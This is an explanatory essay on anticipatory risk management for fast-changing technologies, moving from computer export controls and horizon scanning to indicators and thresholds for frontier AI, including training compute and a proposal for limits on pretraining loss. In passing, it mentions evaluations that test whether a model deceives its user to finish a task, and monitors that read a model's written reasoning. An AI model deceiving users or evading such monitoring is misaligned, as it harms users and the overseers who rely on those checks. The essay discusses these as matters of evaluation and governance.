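# Anticipatory risk management for fast-changing technologies, and how to keep AI evaluation standards current

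## What anticipatory risk management is and why fast change calls for it

Anticipatory risk management means preparing for a technology's possible harms before they occur, with a plan that is meant to be revised. An organisation doing this watches for early signs of danger, states in advance what it will do if the danger reaches a given level, and decides when it will review the plan. Flood planners and drug regulators have worked this way for some time, and AI developers have begun to more recently.

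American export controls on computers show the problem that anticipatory risk management addresses. In 1992, the US Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer faster than 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a speed that then qualified a machine as a supercomputer. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, and the government had raised the licensing threshold for countries such as China and Russia to 190,000 MTOPS.

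### The dilemma of control and the pacing problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard statement of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Control gets harder because other technologies, businesses and habits come to depend on the new technology, so changing it means changing them too. Collingridge called this entrenchment.

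Because nobody can reliably predict a technology's effects, Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct, rather than regulating early. Mistakes should be quick to detect and cheap to fix. When the cost of a fix is unknown, the option with low fixed costs is better, because less money is lost if the choice was wrong. Nuclear power and the US space shuttle were poor choices by this standard because they had long lead times and very large units, and they needed a great deal of capital and specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that most people who cite the dilemma don't go on to discuss these remedies.

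Critics have found the split between "early" and "late" too neat, since engineers and outsiders can influence a technology throughout its development. That seems right, and it helps the case for a revisable plan, which needs a long middle period to work in. Genus and Stirling raise the more awkward objection that Collingridge wanted the people a technology affects to have a say, but did not explain how to identify them in advance or give them any real influence.

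The pacing problem is the gap between the speed of technological change and the speed of lawmaking. It differs from Collingridge's dilemma, because a parliament that could pass a law overnight would still face the first half of the dilemma, which is not knowing what to put in the law. Adam Thierer, a critic of precautionary regulation, disagrees in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), where he argues that the dilemma is much the same idea with a bias towards early control added.

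The computer controls had both problems. They were slow to change. Under a 1998 law, exporters had to notify the government before shipping computers above a set speed to a group of countries that included China and Russia. Any increase in that speed took effect only six months after the president had justified it to Congress. An increase from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS took effect on 1 February 2000, and the Clinton administration announced the next one, to 12,500, the same day. That one took effect in mid-August, and by the end of August the administration had told Congress of a further increase, to 28,000.

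Faster revisions would not have fixed the export limit's other problem, which was that a single machine's performance no longer measured the danger. Engineers had learned to link cheap machines into clusters. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), an audit for the Senate, reported that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, while the licensing level for a single machine was 28,000. A buyer could stay under the limit on every purchase and still build a system well above it. The government had revised the controls five times since 1993, but it had kept updating the value of the same indicator.

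European lawmakers ran into the pacing problem with the EU's AI Act. Its first draft, from 2021, was 108 pages long and contained the word "chatbot" once, as Coulter and Mukherjee reported for Reuters in 2023. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, members of the European Parliament were hurrying to rewrite the draft.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

Since Frank Knight in 1921, economists have distinguished risk, where one can estimate the probabilities, from uncertainty, where one cannot. An insurer pricing car insurance deals with risk because it can estimate accident rates from the records of millions of past drivers. Planners call the harder cases of uncertainty "deep uncertainty". Walker (2014), in *Adapt or Perish*, defines it as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, at least one of three things: how the system works, how likely the outcomes are,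 or how much each outcome matters. More research does not always help, because some of the missing facts do not exist yet.

The distinction changes which decision is sensible. In an example with invented figures, a new product brings a gain of 100 if it is harmless and a loss of 300 if it proves harmful after everyone has adopted it. A regulator can approve it outright, ban it, or approve it in stages, starting with a small monitored release and expanding only if no harm appears. Staging reduces the result by 10 in every case. If the monitoring catches the harm in time, the loss is 50 instead of 300. The table shows the average result of each decision for different probabilities that the product is harmful.

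| Decision | 1% chance of harm | 5% chance of harm | 50% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve outright | 96 | 80 | −100 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Approve in stages, monitoring works | 88.5 | 82.5 | 15 |
| Approve in stages, monitoring fails | 86 | 70 | −110 |

If long experience with similar products puts the chance of harm at 1%, the regulator should weigh costs and benefits once and approve the product, because monitoring would cost more than it saves. Suppose instead that half the experts say 5%, the other half say 50%, and no evidence can settle the disagreement. Outright approval is then a good decision if the chance is 5% but a terrible one if it is 50%. The staged plan comes out ahead on both estimates, so the regulator can act without knowing which is right.

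That result depends heavily on monitoring. If the chance of harm is 50%, the regulator must catch the problem in time in about 88 cases out of 100 for staging to do better than a ban. In real cases of deep uncertainty, experts may dispute the table's 300 as well as its 5%.

### Where the idea comes from

Technology assessment, which began in the United States in the 1960s, was the first organised attempt to study a technology's consequences before they occurred. Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and closed it in 1995, but several European parliaments still run similar offices. Technology assessment typically produced an expert report for legislators. Even an excellent report can go out of date, and it doesn't commit anyone to a later review.

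In the 2000s the American political scientist David Guston and colleagues, working mostly on nanotechnology, developed what they called anticipatory governance. They wanted to build a lasting capacity to think through several possible futures for a technology instead of predicting which would happen, to bring the public into that discussion, and to place social scientists alongside laboratory researchers while the work was still taking shape.

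In 2001, Warren Walker and colleagues developed more detailed methods in work on policymaking under uncertainty. In the version Walker later set out, planners begin with a basic plan, write down the conditions it needs to succeed, and ask how it could fail. They take precautions at once against likely failures. For uncertain ones, they choose "signposts" to monitor and "triggers", the signpost values at which somebody must act. Most distinctively, they prepare the responses before anyone needs them, including the engineering studies and the political and financial arrangements. If monitoring shows that the plan can no longer reach its goals, or if the goals change, they reassess the whole plan. Planners have drawn on these ideas for flood defence in the Thames Estuary and the Rhine delta. Regulators have a related practice called planned adaptation, in which they build provisions for revising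 a rule into it from the start.

The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) carried this line of thought into intergovernmental policy. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, groups its advice under five elements:

- **Guiding values:** governments settle which values a technology should serve, and build them into research and design as well as regulation.
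- **Strategic intelligence:** they look for weak signals of important technologies, then assess the risks and possible futures of those that matter.
- **Stakeholder engagement:** they involve the public and outside experts early, while taking care that loud vested interests do not dominate.
- **Agile regulation:** they reassess rules repeatedly, run supervised trials and make use of non-binding standards.
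- **International cooperation:** they work towards common evidence and technical standards across borders.

The OECD has since built more specific tools on the framework, including a toolkit for neurotechnology and, with the World Health Organization, one for health technologies. Its paper *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies* describes both. Another OECD paper, *Steering AI's future* (2025), applies the five elements to AI. The five elements are best read as a list of what a government should attend to. A country could follow all of them and still not have agreed what happens when a particular measurement passes a particular level. Walker's signposts and triggers are meant to specify that.

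### The working cycle

Together, these traditions suggest a cycle of eight steps. The example shows how officials could have applied each step to the computer controls.

1. **Scan.** Look for early signs of developments that may matter, such as university laboratories wiring cheap computers together.
2. **Choose indicators.** Pick quantities that tell something about approaching danger. The speed of the best cluster that a buyer can assemble from uncontrolled parts would have been a better choice than the speed of one machine.
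3. **Commit.** Promise a stated response to a stated condition: if such clusters pass the licensing level, the licensing of single machines gives way to something else.
4. **Review.** Set the dates and events that oblige officials to reopen the plan, so that reopening it does not depend on somebody's enthusiasm.
5. **Test.** Measure the indicator, in this case by building a cluster and running it.
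6. **Judge.** Decide whether the result really meets the condition, given the errors in the measurement.
7. **Act.** Carry out the promised response.
8. **Revise.** Change whatever the experience has shown to be wrong, including the indicator.

In practice, the early steps went fairly well. A Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned concluded in 1995 that MTOPS had become a poor measure for export control. But the Wassenaar Arrangement, the international group that coordinates such controls, did not approve a replacement until December 2005, ten years later, and American law still referred to MTOPS after that. Officials had the information but had not committed in advance to making a decision based on it.

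A plan can also go wrong by treating one early judgement as settled. Collingridge's example was Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings set a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Kehoe so dominated the field that few people could challenge the limit. The cycle offers some protection against this, but only if someone independent does the judging and revising.

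### Precaution and waiting

There are two older answers to Collingridge's dilemma, and both have more going for them than their opponents usually allow.

The precautionary principle comes in a mild and a strict form. Governments adopted the mild form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse delaying cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. Anticipatory risk management is compatible with that. The strict form requires developers to show that a technology is harmless before anyone may use it. The best argument for the strict form is that a plan can learn from experience only if the experience is survivable. If the first clear sign of harm is the catastrophe itself, the monitoring in the constructed example has failed by definition, and the bottom row of the table applies. For dangers of that kind, a ban or a very long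 delay may well be the right choice. But hardly any new technology could meet the strict standard, and some that would fail it prevent more harm than they cause. Walker similarly argues that planning for the worst case tends to be very expensive and can still fail, because the surprise that arrives may not be the one the planners had in mind.

There is also a serious argument for waiting for harm before regulating. People who regulate early write rules for the dangers they can imagine, using the measures they have, and then the rules become entrenched too. The computer controls are good evidence of this. In January 2001 President Clinton supported ending them because there was no meaningful standard, but the 1998 law required him to keep them. Meanwhile, American manufacturers complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors. Waiting works well when harm appears quickly, stays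 small and can be undone, which is close to what Collingridge meant by a technology that is insensitive to error. It works badly when damage builds up unseen for years, or when millions of people already rely on the product by the time anyone notices.

Anticipatory risk management is therefore best suited to dangers that come with some warning and leave some time to respond. Those who use it have to fund monitoring that may never find anything and keep promises they made when the danger still looked remote. Precaution is the better approach when there would be no warning, and waiting is better when mistakes would do little harm.

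### Terms for the AI case

AI is the main example from here on. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, so a model can stop being one within months without changing.

Developers build such a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and other data, which gives it broad knowledge and many general skills. The developer then turns it into a usable system through further training, which may use examples of good answers, people's ratings of the model's answers, or tasks such as mathematics and programming where a computer can check the result. The model can gain more abilities after training when somebody connects it to new tools or gives it more time to work on a problem.

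Engineers do not add most of these abilities one by one, so they have to test a system to find out which ones it has. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Evaluators might test whether a model can break into a protected computer network, or whether it deceives its user when deception would help it finish a task. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Like MTOPS, benchmarks are convenient because they reduce a complicated machine to one number, and they can lose their meaning in a similar way.

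A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on severe risks. It lists the dangers the company will test for, the capability levels it treats as thresholds, and the safeguards it promises to have in place when a model reaches them. Most of these frameworks began as voluntary commitments, and the company usually runs the tests and decides whether the model has passed under its own framework.

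## Scanning for coming developments and deciding which matter

Horizon scanning, the first step of the cycle, is the search for early signs. The OECD's *Tools for agility* (2025) distinguishes it from trend analysis, which extrapolates from existing data. Horizon scanners look for developments that have barely begun, such as a first laboratory result or an unusual patent, and many of these "weak signals" come to nothing. In the export-control case, the hard part would have been picking out the first reports of linked computers from hundreds of other computing reports that led nowhere.

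### Setting the question and gathering signals

A scan starts with a question narrow enough to guide a search. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, in *Scanning horizons in research, policy and practice*, advise organisers to decide which field and region to cover, how far ahead to look, who will take part and who will use the results. A trial search often shows that the question is too broad. The US Forest Service began with "natural resources and the environment", found this unmanageable and narrowed it to "forests". Asking "What will AI change?" would also be too broad, whereas "Which new abilities of AI systems could help someone attack a power grid within three years?" gives scanners something specific to look for.

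Both people and software can gather the signals. People read papers, and they learn about unpublished work by going to conferences and asking colleagues. Software covers far more material. The German research ministry has a dashboard that tracks publications, patents, start-ups and venture capital for more than 90 technologies. Text-mining programs search large collections of documents for patterns such as the spread of a new acronym, which suggests that researchers have begun to treat an idea as established. Organisers can also ask a crowd for the probability of a defined event by a given date, and treat a sudden shift in the answers as a signal.

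Each source misses some developments. A keyword search requires some idea of what to look for, and it cannot reach companies' private documents. This second limit matters a great deal for AI, because developers learn what a model can do before they publish anything about it. Foresight practitioners surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025) worried that AI tools lean on English-language and Western sources, which can hide signals from elsewhere. Reports of AI accidents and near misses would help fill the gaps, but few countries have a dependable way to collect them. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near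 misses.

Next, the scanners remove duplicates by tracing each report to its origin and grouping the reports by development. They treat ten news stories about one laboratory result as a single signal, but count the same result from ten independent laboratories as ten pieces of evidence for one development. Simply counting stories would favor the topics with the most publicity.

### Scoring signals with the Delphi method

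Many scans rank their signals with the Delphi method, in which participants score privately, consider the group's evidence and arguments, and then score again. Conservation scientists have used a version of it every year since 2009 to look for new threats and opportunities for wildlife.

About 25 specialists each submit two to five short descriptions of developments. A facilitator removes the names and circulates the list, and everyone scores each item on how well it combines novelty, plausibility and possible impact. The highest-scoring items, roughly twice as many as the final list needs, go to a second stage. Each participant then investigates about five items that somebody else proposed, usually outside their own subject, in the hope that they will bring fewer preconceptions. The group discusses every remaining item at a workshop, still without knowing who proposed it, and then scores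 again in private. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which 26 panellists scored 96 issues, discussed 35 and chose 15, including the changes in land use that appetite-suppressing drugs could cause.

Anonymity keeps participants from favouring an idea because of who proposed it, and lets them change their minds without embarrassment. As early as the 1970s, critics complained that the method presents opinion as systematic prediction. Wintle and colleagues reply that it has produced better forecasts and group judgements than ordinary meetings, the relevant comparison if the alternative is a committee.

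Repeated discussion doesn't always produce agreement, though. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, had specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with a strong forecasting record) debate threats to humanity's survival for four months. Neither group changed the other's views much, despite incentives to share their best arguments. An average score can hide a split like that. If half a panel gives a signal 9 out of 10 and the other half gives it 1, the average is 5, the same as if everyone had given it 5. The divided signal deserves more investigation, so organisers should look at the spread of scores as well as the average.

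Panels tend to drift towards well-known topics, so the conservation organisers may ask each participant whether they have heard of an issue and drop the familiar ones. Novelty is a sensible criterion for a scan meant to find surprises, but it is a poor measure of danger. A familiar threat that is getting worse should move to regular monitoring instead of being dropped.

Likelihood causes more trouble. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, point out that AI risks have little history behind them, that the models keep changing, and that behaviour in a controlled test does not always predict behaviour in use. A panellist's likelihood score for an AI risk may therefore reflect little more than general optimism or pessimism. Qiao and colleagues offer a way round this by sorting risks according to the response they need:

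- **Harms that happen often and spread fast** call for quick containment.
- **Harms that build up slowly** call for sustained monitoring and early adjustment.
- **Harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse** call for tests before release, with thresholds set in advance.
- **Everything else** gets routine oversight and periodic review.

A panel can usually agree on which of these groups a risk belongs to even when its members' probabilities are far apart.

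### What a filter keeps and loses

In a hypothetical example, a scan collects 200 signals, of which 10 matter. A fairly good scoring panel keeps 80% of the signals that matter and 20% of the rest, so its list contains 8 of the 10 and 38 of the other 190. Only 17% of the 46 signals on the list matter, and the panel has dropped 2 important ones.

In a second round, the panel can either rescore the 46 signals that passed and keep only those that pass again, or rescore the 154 rejected signals and add any that pass. The table shows average results, assuming the second round is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first round's.

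| Procedure | Signals kept | Kept signals that matter | Share that matters | Important signals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 10 | 5% | 0 |
| One round | 46 | 8 | 17% | 2 |
| Score the 46 again, keep those that pass twice | 14 | 6.4 | 46% | 3.6 |
| Score the 154 rejects again, keep those that pass once | 78 | 9.6 | 12% | 0.4 |

The stricter procedure produces a much better-looking list. Compared with one round, it saves the organisation 32 follow-up investigations but misses another 1.6 important signals, or one for every 20 investigations saved. The lenient procedure requires 32 more investigations than one round and recovers 1.6 important signals. Leaving aside the effort of scoring, the choice therefore depends on whether missing an important signal would be worse than carrying out 20 more investigations. For a possible catastrophe it nearly always would be, so the organisation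 should accept a list that consists mostly of false alarms.

The assumption that the second round is independent of the first is optimistic. If the same people score the same descriptions a week later, they will mostly repeat their first answers, and the list will stay close to 46. The conservation panel's investigation stage helps because it gives people new evidence before they score again.

The task is also harder when few signals matter. If only 2 of the 200 signals matter, the same panel lists about 41, of which about 4% matter. A recipient who has followed up 20 of those and found nothing may reasonably stop reading, even though the panel is as skilled as before. Organisers should tell recipients roughly how many false alarms to expect, and keep the rejected signals on file for the next scheduled review.

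### How governments scan

Governments and international bodies run many of these exercises. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) draws on 129 of them from 2020 to 2025. Part of the evidence came from *Scan of scans*, a project at the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI. Its researchers gathered and synthesised 64 openly available technology scans and helped to classify the organisations that run them.

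The OECD found a wide variety of practice, from single government units to international programmes, and a growing set of methods that includes AI-assisted analysis. Advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering stood out among the technologies. The OECD also found that early signals are difficult to interpret and that scanning needs robust standards and more international collaboration. Without shared standards, two governments can scan the same field over different time spans, score the signals on different scales, and have no way of telling whether they disagree. Most of the 129 exercises are also too recent for anyone to know whether they picked the right developments.

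*Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* (Polchar, 2024) sets out another OECD method, which goes further in interpreting scan results. Countries can use it to identify large, unfamiliar risks that cross borders. It starts with a scan that draws on weak signals, patents, crowd forecasts and generative AI. Participants then work out consequences with a "futures wheel", writing a development in the middle of a page, its direct effects around it, and the effects of those effects further out. They use cross-impact analysis to consider how each development would change the likelihood of the others. Finally, they imagine several futures, which Polchar calls "Risk-Worlds", to see how the risks might appear and interact in each.

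Cross-impact analysis corrects a fault in ordinary scoring, which treats each signal on its own. Suppose a panel gives two events a 10% chance each. If they are unrelated, the chance of both is 1%. If the first would raise the chance of the second to 50%, the chance of both is 5%, and a country that scored the two separately would have underestimated it fivefold. The method's weakness is that participants must also estimate conditional probabilities, with no additional data. Polchar's stated aim is to widen the range of futures a government considers, and the method is more convincing for that purpose than for estimating probabilities.

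Polchar's method supports the OECD's *Framework on Management of Emerging Critical Risks*, a seven-step process that moves from identifying risks to sharing information, checking how well a country could manage those risks, running exercises and writing strategic plans.

### How accurate scans and forecasts have been

Few organisers have gone back to see how their scans turned out. In *Ten Years On* (2019), Sutherland and colleagues revisited the 15 topics from their first conservation scan, in 2009. They reviewed what had happened on each topic, tracked how often scientific papers and news stories mentioned it, and scored how its importance had changed using a Delphi-style process. Five topics, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects and three had not emerged.

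So 11 of the 15 had at least a moderate effect, and the panel seems to have been early. When researchers questioned global conservation organisations in 2010, 77% had not heard of the microplastics issue and 54% had not heard of synthetic meat. This record is encouraging, but the organisers were judging their own scan, and "moderate effects" is a low bar. The review also gives little information about what the panel missed. The constructed example stipulates its 2 lost signals, but counting them in a real scan would mean listing everything that became important over ten years and checking it against the original long list. Wintle and colleagues say that such work is still needed.

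Even for topics on the list, it is hard to judge which ones were hits. More newspaper articles show that a topic has gained attention, not that it has caused harm, and the scan itself may have attracted some of that attention. A topic that has not emerged after ten years may do so after fifteen. A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. If a government reads about an invasive species and keeps it out by closing its route in, reviewers will record that the threat did not emerge. Vague entries create false hits, because something will always happen that fits "AI and security". Organisers of the conservation scans have found that specific issues work best, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic (*Conservation issues on the horizon*, The Applied Ecologist, 2019).

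Forecasting questions avoid much of this because the organisers fix the event and the deadline in advance. The tournament in which Karger and colleagues found so little persuasion was held in 2022 with 169 participants. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results. Four of these outcomes concerned AI progress. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts), and the fourth was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to each actual outcome.

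| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An event given a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times, so a single such surprise does not prove the forecast was bad. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence of error. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But faster progress in AI generally would have made all of them more likely, so the record looks more like one large mistake than four separate ones. The experts made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

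The forecasters expected green technology to advance faster than it did, so they did not underestimate change in every field. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favoured the simple rules, so their success doesn't prove that a trend line would have predicted the AI results. Still, as an easy precaution, organisers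 who have a sound measure of AI progress can extend its trend alongside the panel's forecast and ask the panel to explain any large difference.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found no link between short-term accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. Governments therefore cannot yet use accuracy on the near-term questions to decide whose long-range warnings to believe.

### Getting somebody to respond

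A common objection to scanning is that officials read the results and then ignore them. Wintle and colleagues largely concede this, and say it is more likely when researchers produce a scan that no policymaker requested, since it may be unclear who is responsible for using it. Scans also rely on thin evidence, which makes them hard for a government to use when it wants solid evidence before making policy. Balzer, in an essay on linking foresight to policy, adds that short-term politics and reactions to crises often push such work aside.

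Better scanning technology will not remove the need to decide which developments matter, and it could lead people to neglect that work. Cuhls (2019), in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, describes practitioners' fear that decision-makers will be so impressed by automated scanning that they think the information is enough and don't interpret it. The OECD's *Strengthening national systems for managing emerging critical risks* compared Ireland, Israel, Korea and the United States, and found that exercises to rehearse a response to emerging risks were not widespread. Korea had held some, but could have linked them more closely to its foresight work.

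Several organisations have tried to improve how scanning results reach decision-makers. Britain's 2013 Day Review recommended shorter reports on specific subjects, championed by the people who would use them in strategic decisions. It is unclear how fully the government followed this advice. The UK Government Office for Science now scans every week and sends a shortlist to a wider group of analysts. They can put the most important items into an early-warning brief for senior policymakers, who are not obliged to act on it.

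Antarctic researchers tied their scan to spending. They collected about 1,000 scientific questions, which 75 representatives narrowed to the 80 most important. In a follow-up project, scientists, research funders and the people who run polar logistics worked out which technologies the research would need, how long those would take to develop and what they would cost. National programmes have since used the results to set goals and guide investment. The drawback is that people who may receive the money help choose the priorities. This is tolerable for research questions, but it would be a more serious problem if a company's future sales depended on which dangers were listed.

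The clearest case of a signal changing a rule comes from Australia, where the government uses a web-based system called IBIS to watch for animal and plant diseases. Software collects reports and registered experts sort them. One report concerned a herpes virus at a British oyster farm that had bought used equipment from a diseased farm in France. The analysts found that businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad, so the government began decontaminating all used aquaculture equipment on arrival. The signal was specific, the remedy was cheap, and the authority that received the signal already controlled the border, but warnings about future AI abilities usually have none of these advantages.

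Requiring officials to reply to a scan's findings would help where the remedy is less obvious. When the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, makes a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. An AI agency could similarly assign each shortlisted signal to a named official, who would have to act on it, monitor it regularly or reject it with reasons. Officials could still send empty replies, but a written refusal leaves a record of who decided and why, which later reviewers can compare with what happened.

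## Choosing indicators and setting thresholds

Once an organisation decides to monitor a danger, it must choose an indicator to track and set a threshold, the level at which a stated response is due. A threshold can be a number or a description of something a technology can do.

An indicator can have merits and still fail, as MTOPS did in the computer export controls. Officials could calculate the rating from a machine's specifications, and it meant the same thing for every manufacturer, but it no longer reflected the danger once people could combine cheap machines into clusters.

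A good indicator changes early enough for someone to respond before the harm occurs. It tracks the harm, so a worse reading means more danger. Different organisations can compare their readings, and a company cannot easily improve its reading without reducing the danger. Finally, a good indicator is quick and inexpensive to measure, because people put off measurements that aren't. The table applies these tests to five indicators for AI.

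| Indicator | Moves before the harm? | Tracks the harm? | Comparable? | Hard to game? | Cheap to read? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, developers know it before training starts | Loosely, and less each year | Yes, if everyone counts the same operations | Fairly | Yes, for the developer |
| Pretraining loss | Yes, before later training | Partly, it misses later training | Only on the same text and in the same units | No | Yes, for the developer |
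| Capability index | Yes, if testing precedes use | Tracks general ability, not particular dangers | Only with the same benchmarks | Partly | Moderately |
| Incident count | No, apart from near misses | Directly, but only for reported harm | Poorly | No | Yes, once a reporting system exists |
| Described dangerous capability | Yes, if testing precedes use | Closely | Only if the tests match | Fairly | No |

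The earliest and cheapest indicators are also the furthest from any particular harm, so an organisation will usually need more than one.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer's computers perform while training a model. For example, 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 in 100 days. The developer can calculate this figure before training begins. Chip purchases and electricity bills make it hard to falsify.

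Lawmakers like these qualities. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents, but can try to rebut the presumption. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later training as well as the original run.

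Compute becomes a less reliable indicator of danger over time because engineers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needed 10^26 operations would need about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after that. A developer could reproduce it without reaching even the EU's lower threshold after about 15 months, or after about 25 months if efficiency improved only threefold a year.

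To keep covering models of the same capability, lawmakers would therefore have to cut the threshold by a factor of six every year. Each cut would bring in more small developers, including some whose inefficient methods produce nothing dangerous. The export-control officials, by contrast, had to keep raising their limit as ordinary computers got faster.

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude's developer, Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If that count includes the later training that SB 53 also counts, those models fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model. Outsiders had typically guessed too high, so compute is easy to determine only for people who can see the company's records.

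Compute is still a reasonable first filter for deciding who must run tests and report the results, which is roughly how the EU uses it, but it is not enough to determine which models are dangerous.

### Pretraining loss and the proposal for common limits

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should instead compare models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

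To measure a model's loss, a tester gives the model a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and notes the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. Perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale, and "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models are below 0.8. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% to above 45%.

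Pachocki argues for the measure on the grounds that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, while other methods mainly harness it. If so, falling loss could warn of abilities nobody has thought to test for. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's request that developers adopt common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (Reuters, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief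 executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea.

Pachocki did not say where to set the first limit, and the choice is urgent if loss is falling fast. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models on a held-out sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. For example, a developer whose loss starts at 0.8 would reach 0.69 in five years at the old rate and in eight to nine months at the new one.

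There are reasons to doubt that the new rate will last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the bend in the graph coincides with a model that combined two years of research. On that account, much of the drop was OpenAI catching up on delayed progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the shape may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but notes that OpenAI's test sample was small. A limit should not depend on which of these views is right. Developers would do better to agree on it while the nearest model is still some way off, since the fast estimate leaves less than a year.

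### Kaplan's reply and the other objections

Kaplan welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures behind this objection, pairing OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, a single number for general ability that analysts estimate from many benchmarks.

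| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but does not show the most it can do. That is a serious defect in a safety limit, which is meant to rule out models that are too capable.

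In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that a limit on loss would leave about 52% of the usual rate of progress, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov fitted an equation to data from 19 reasoning models with published weights, predicting each model's capability score from its loss and release date. Models with the same loss gained 6.9 points a year, while the best models of this type gained 13.3. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. The estimate may also be too low, because a company that could no longer improve its pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

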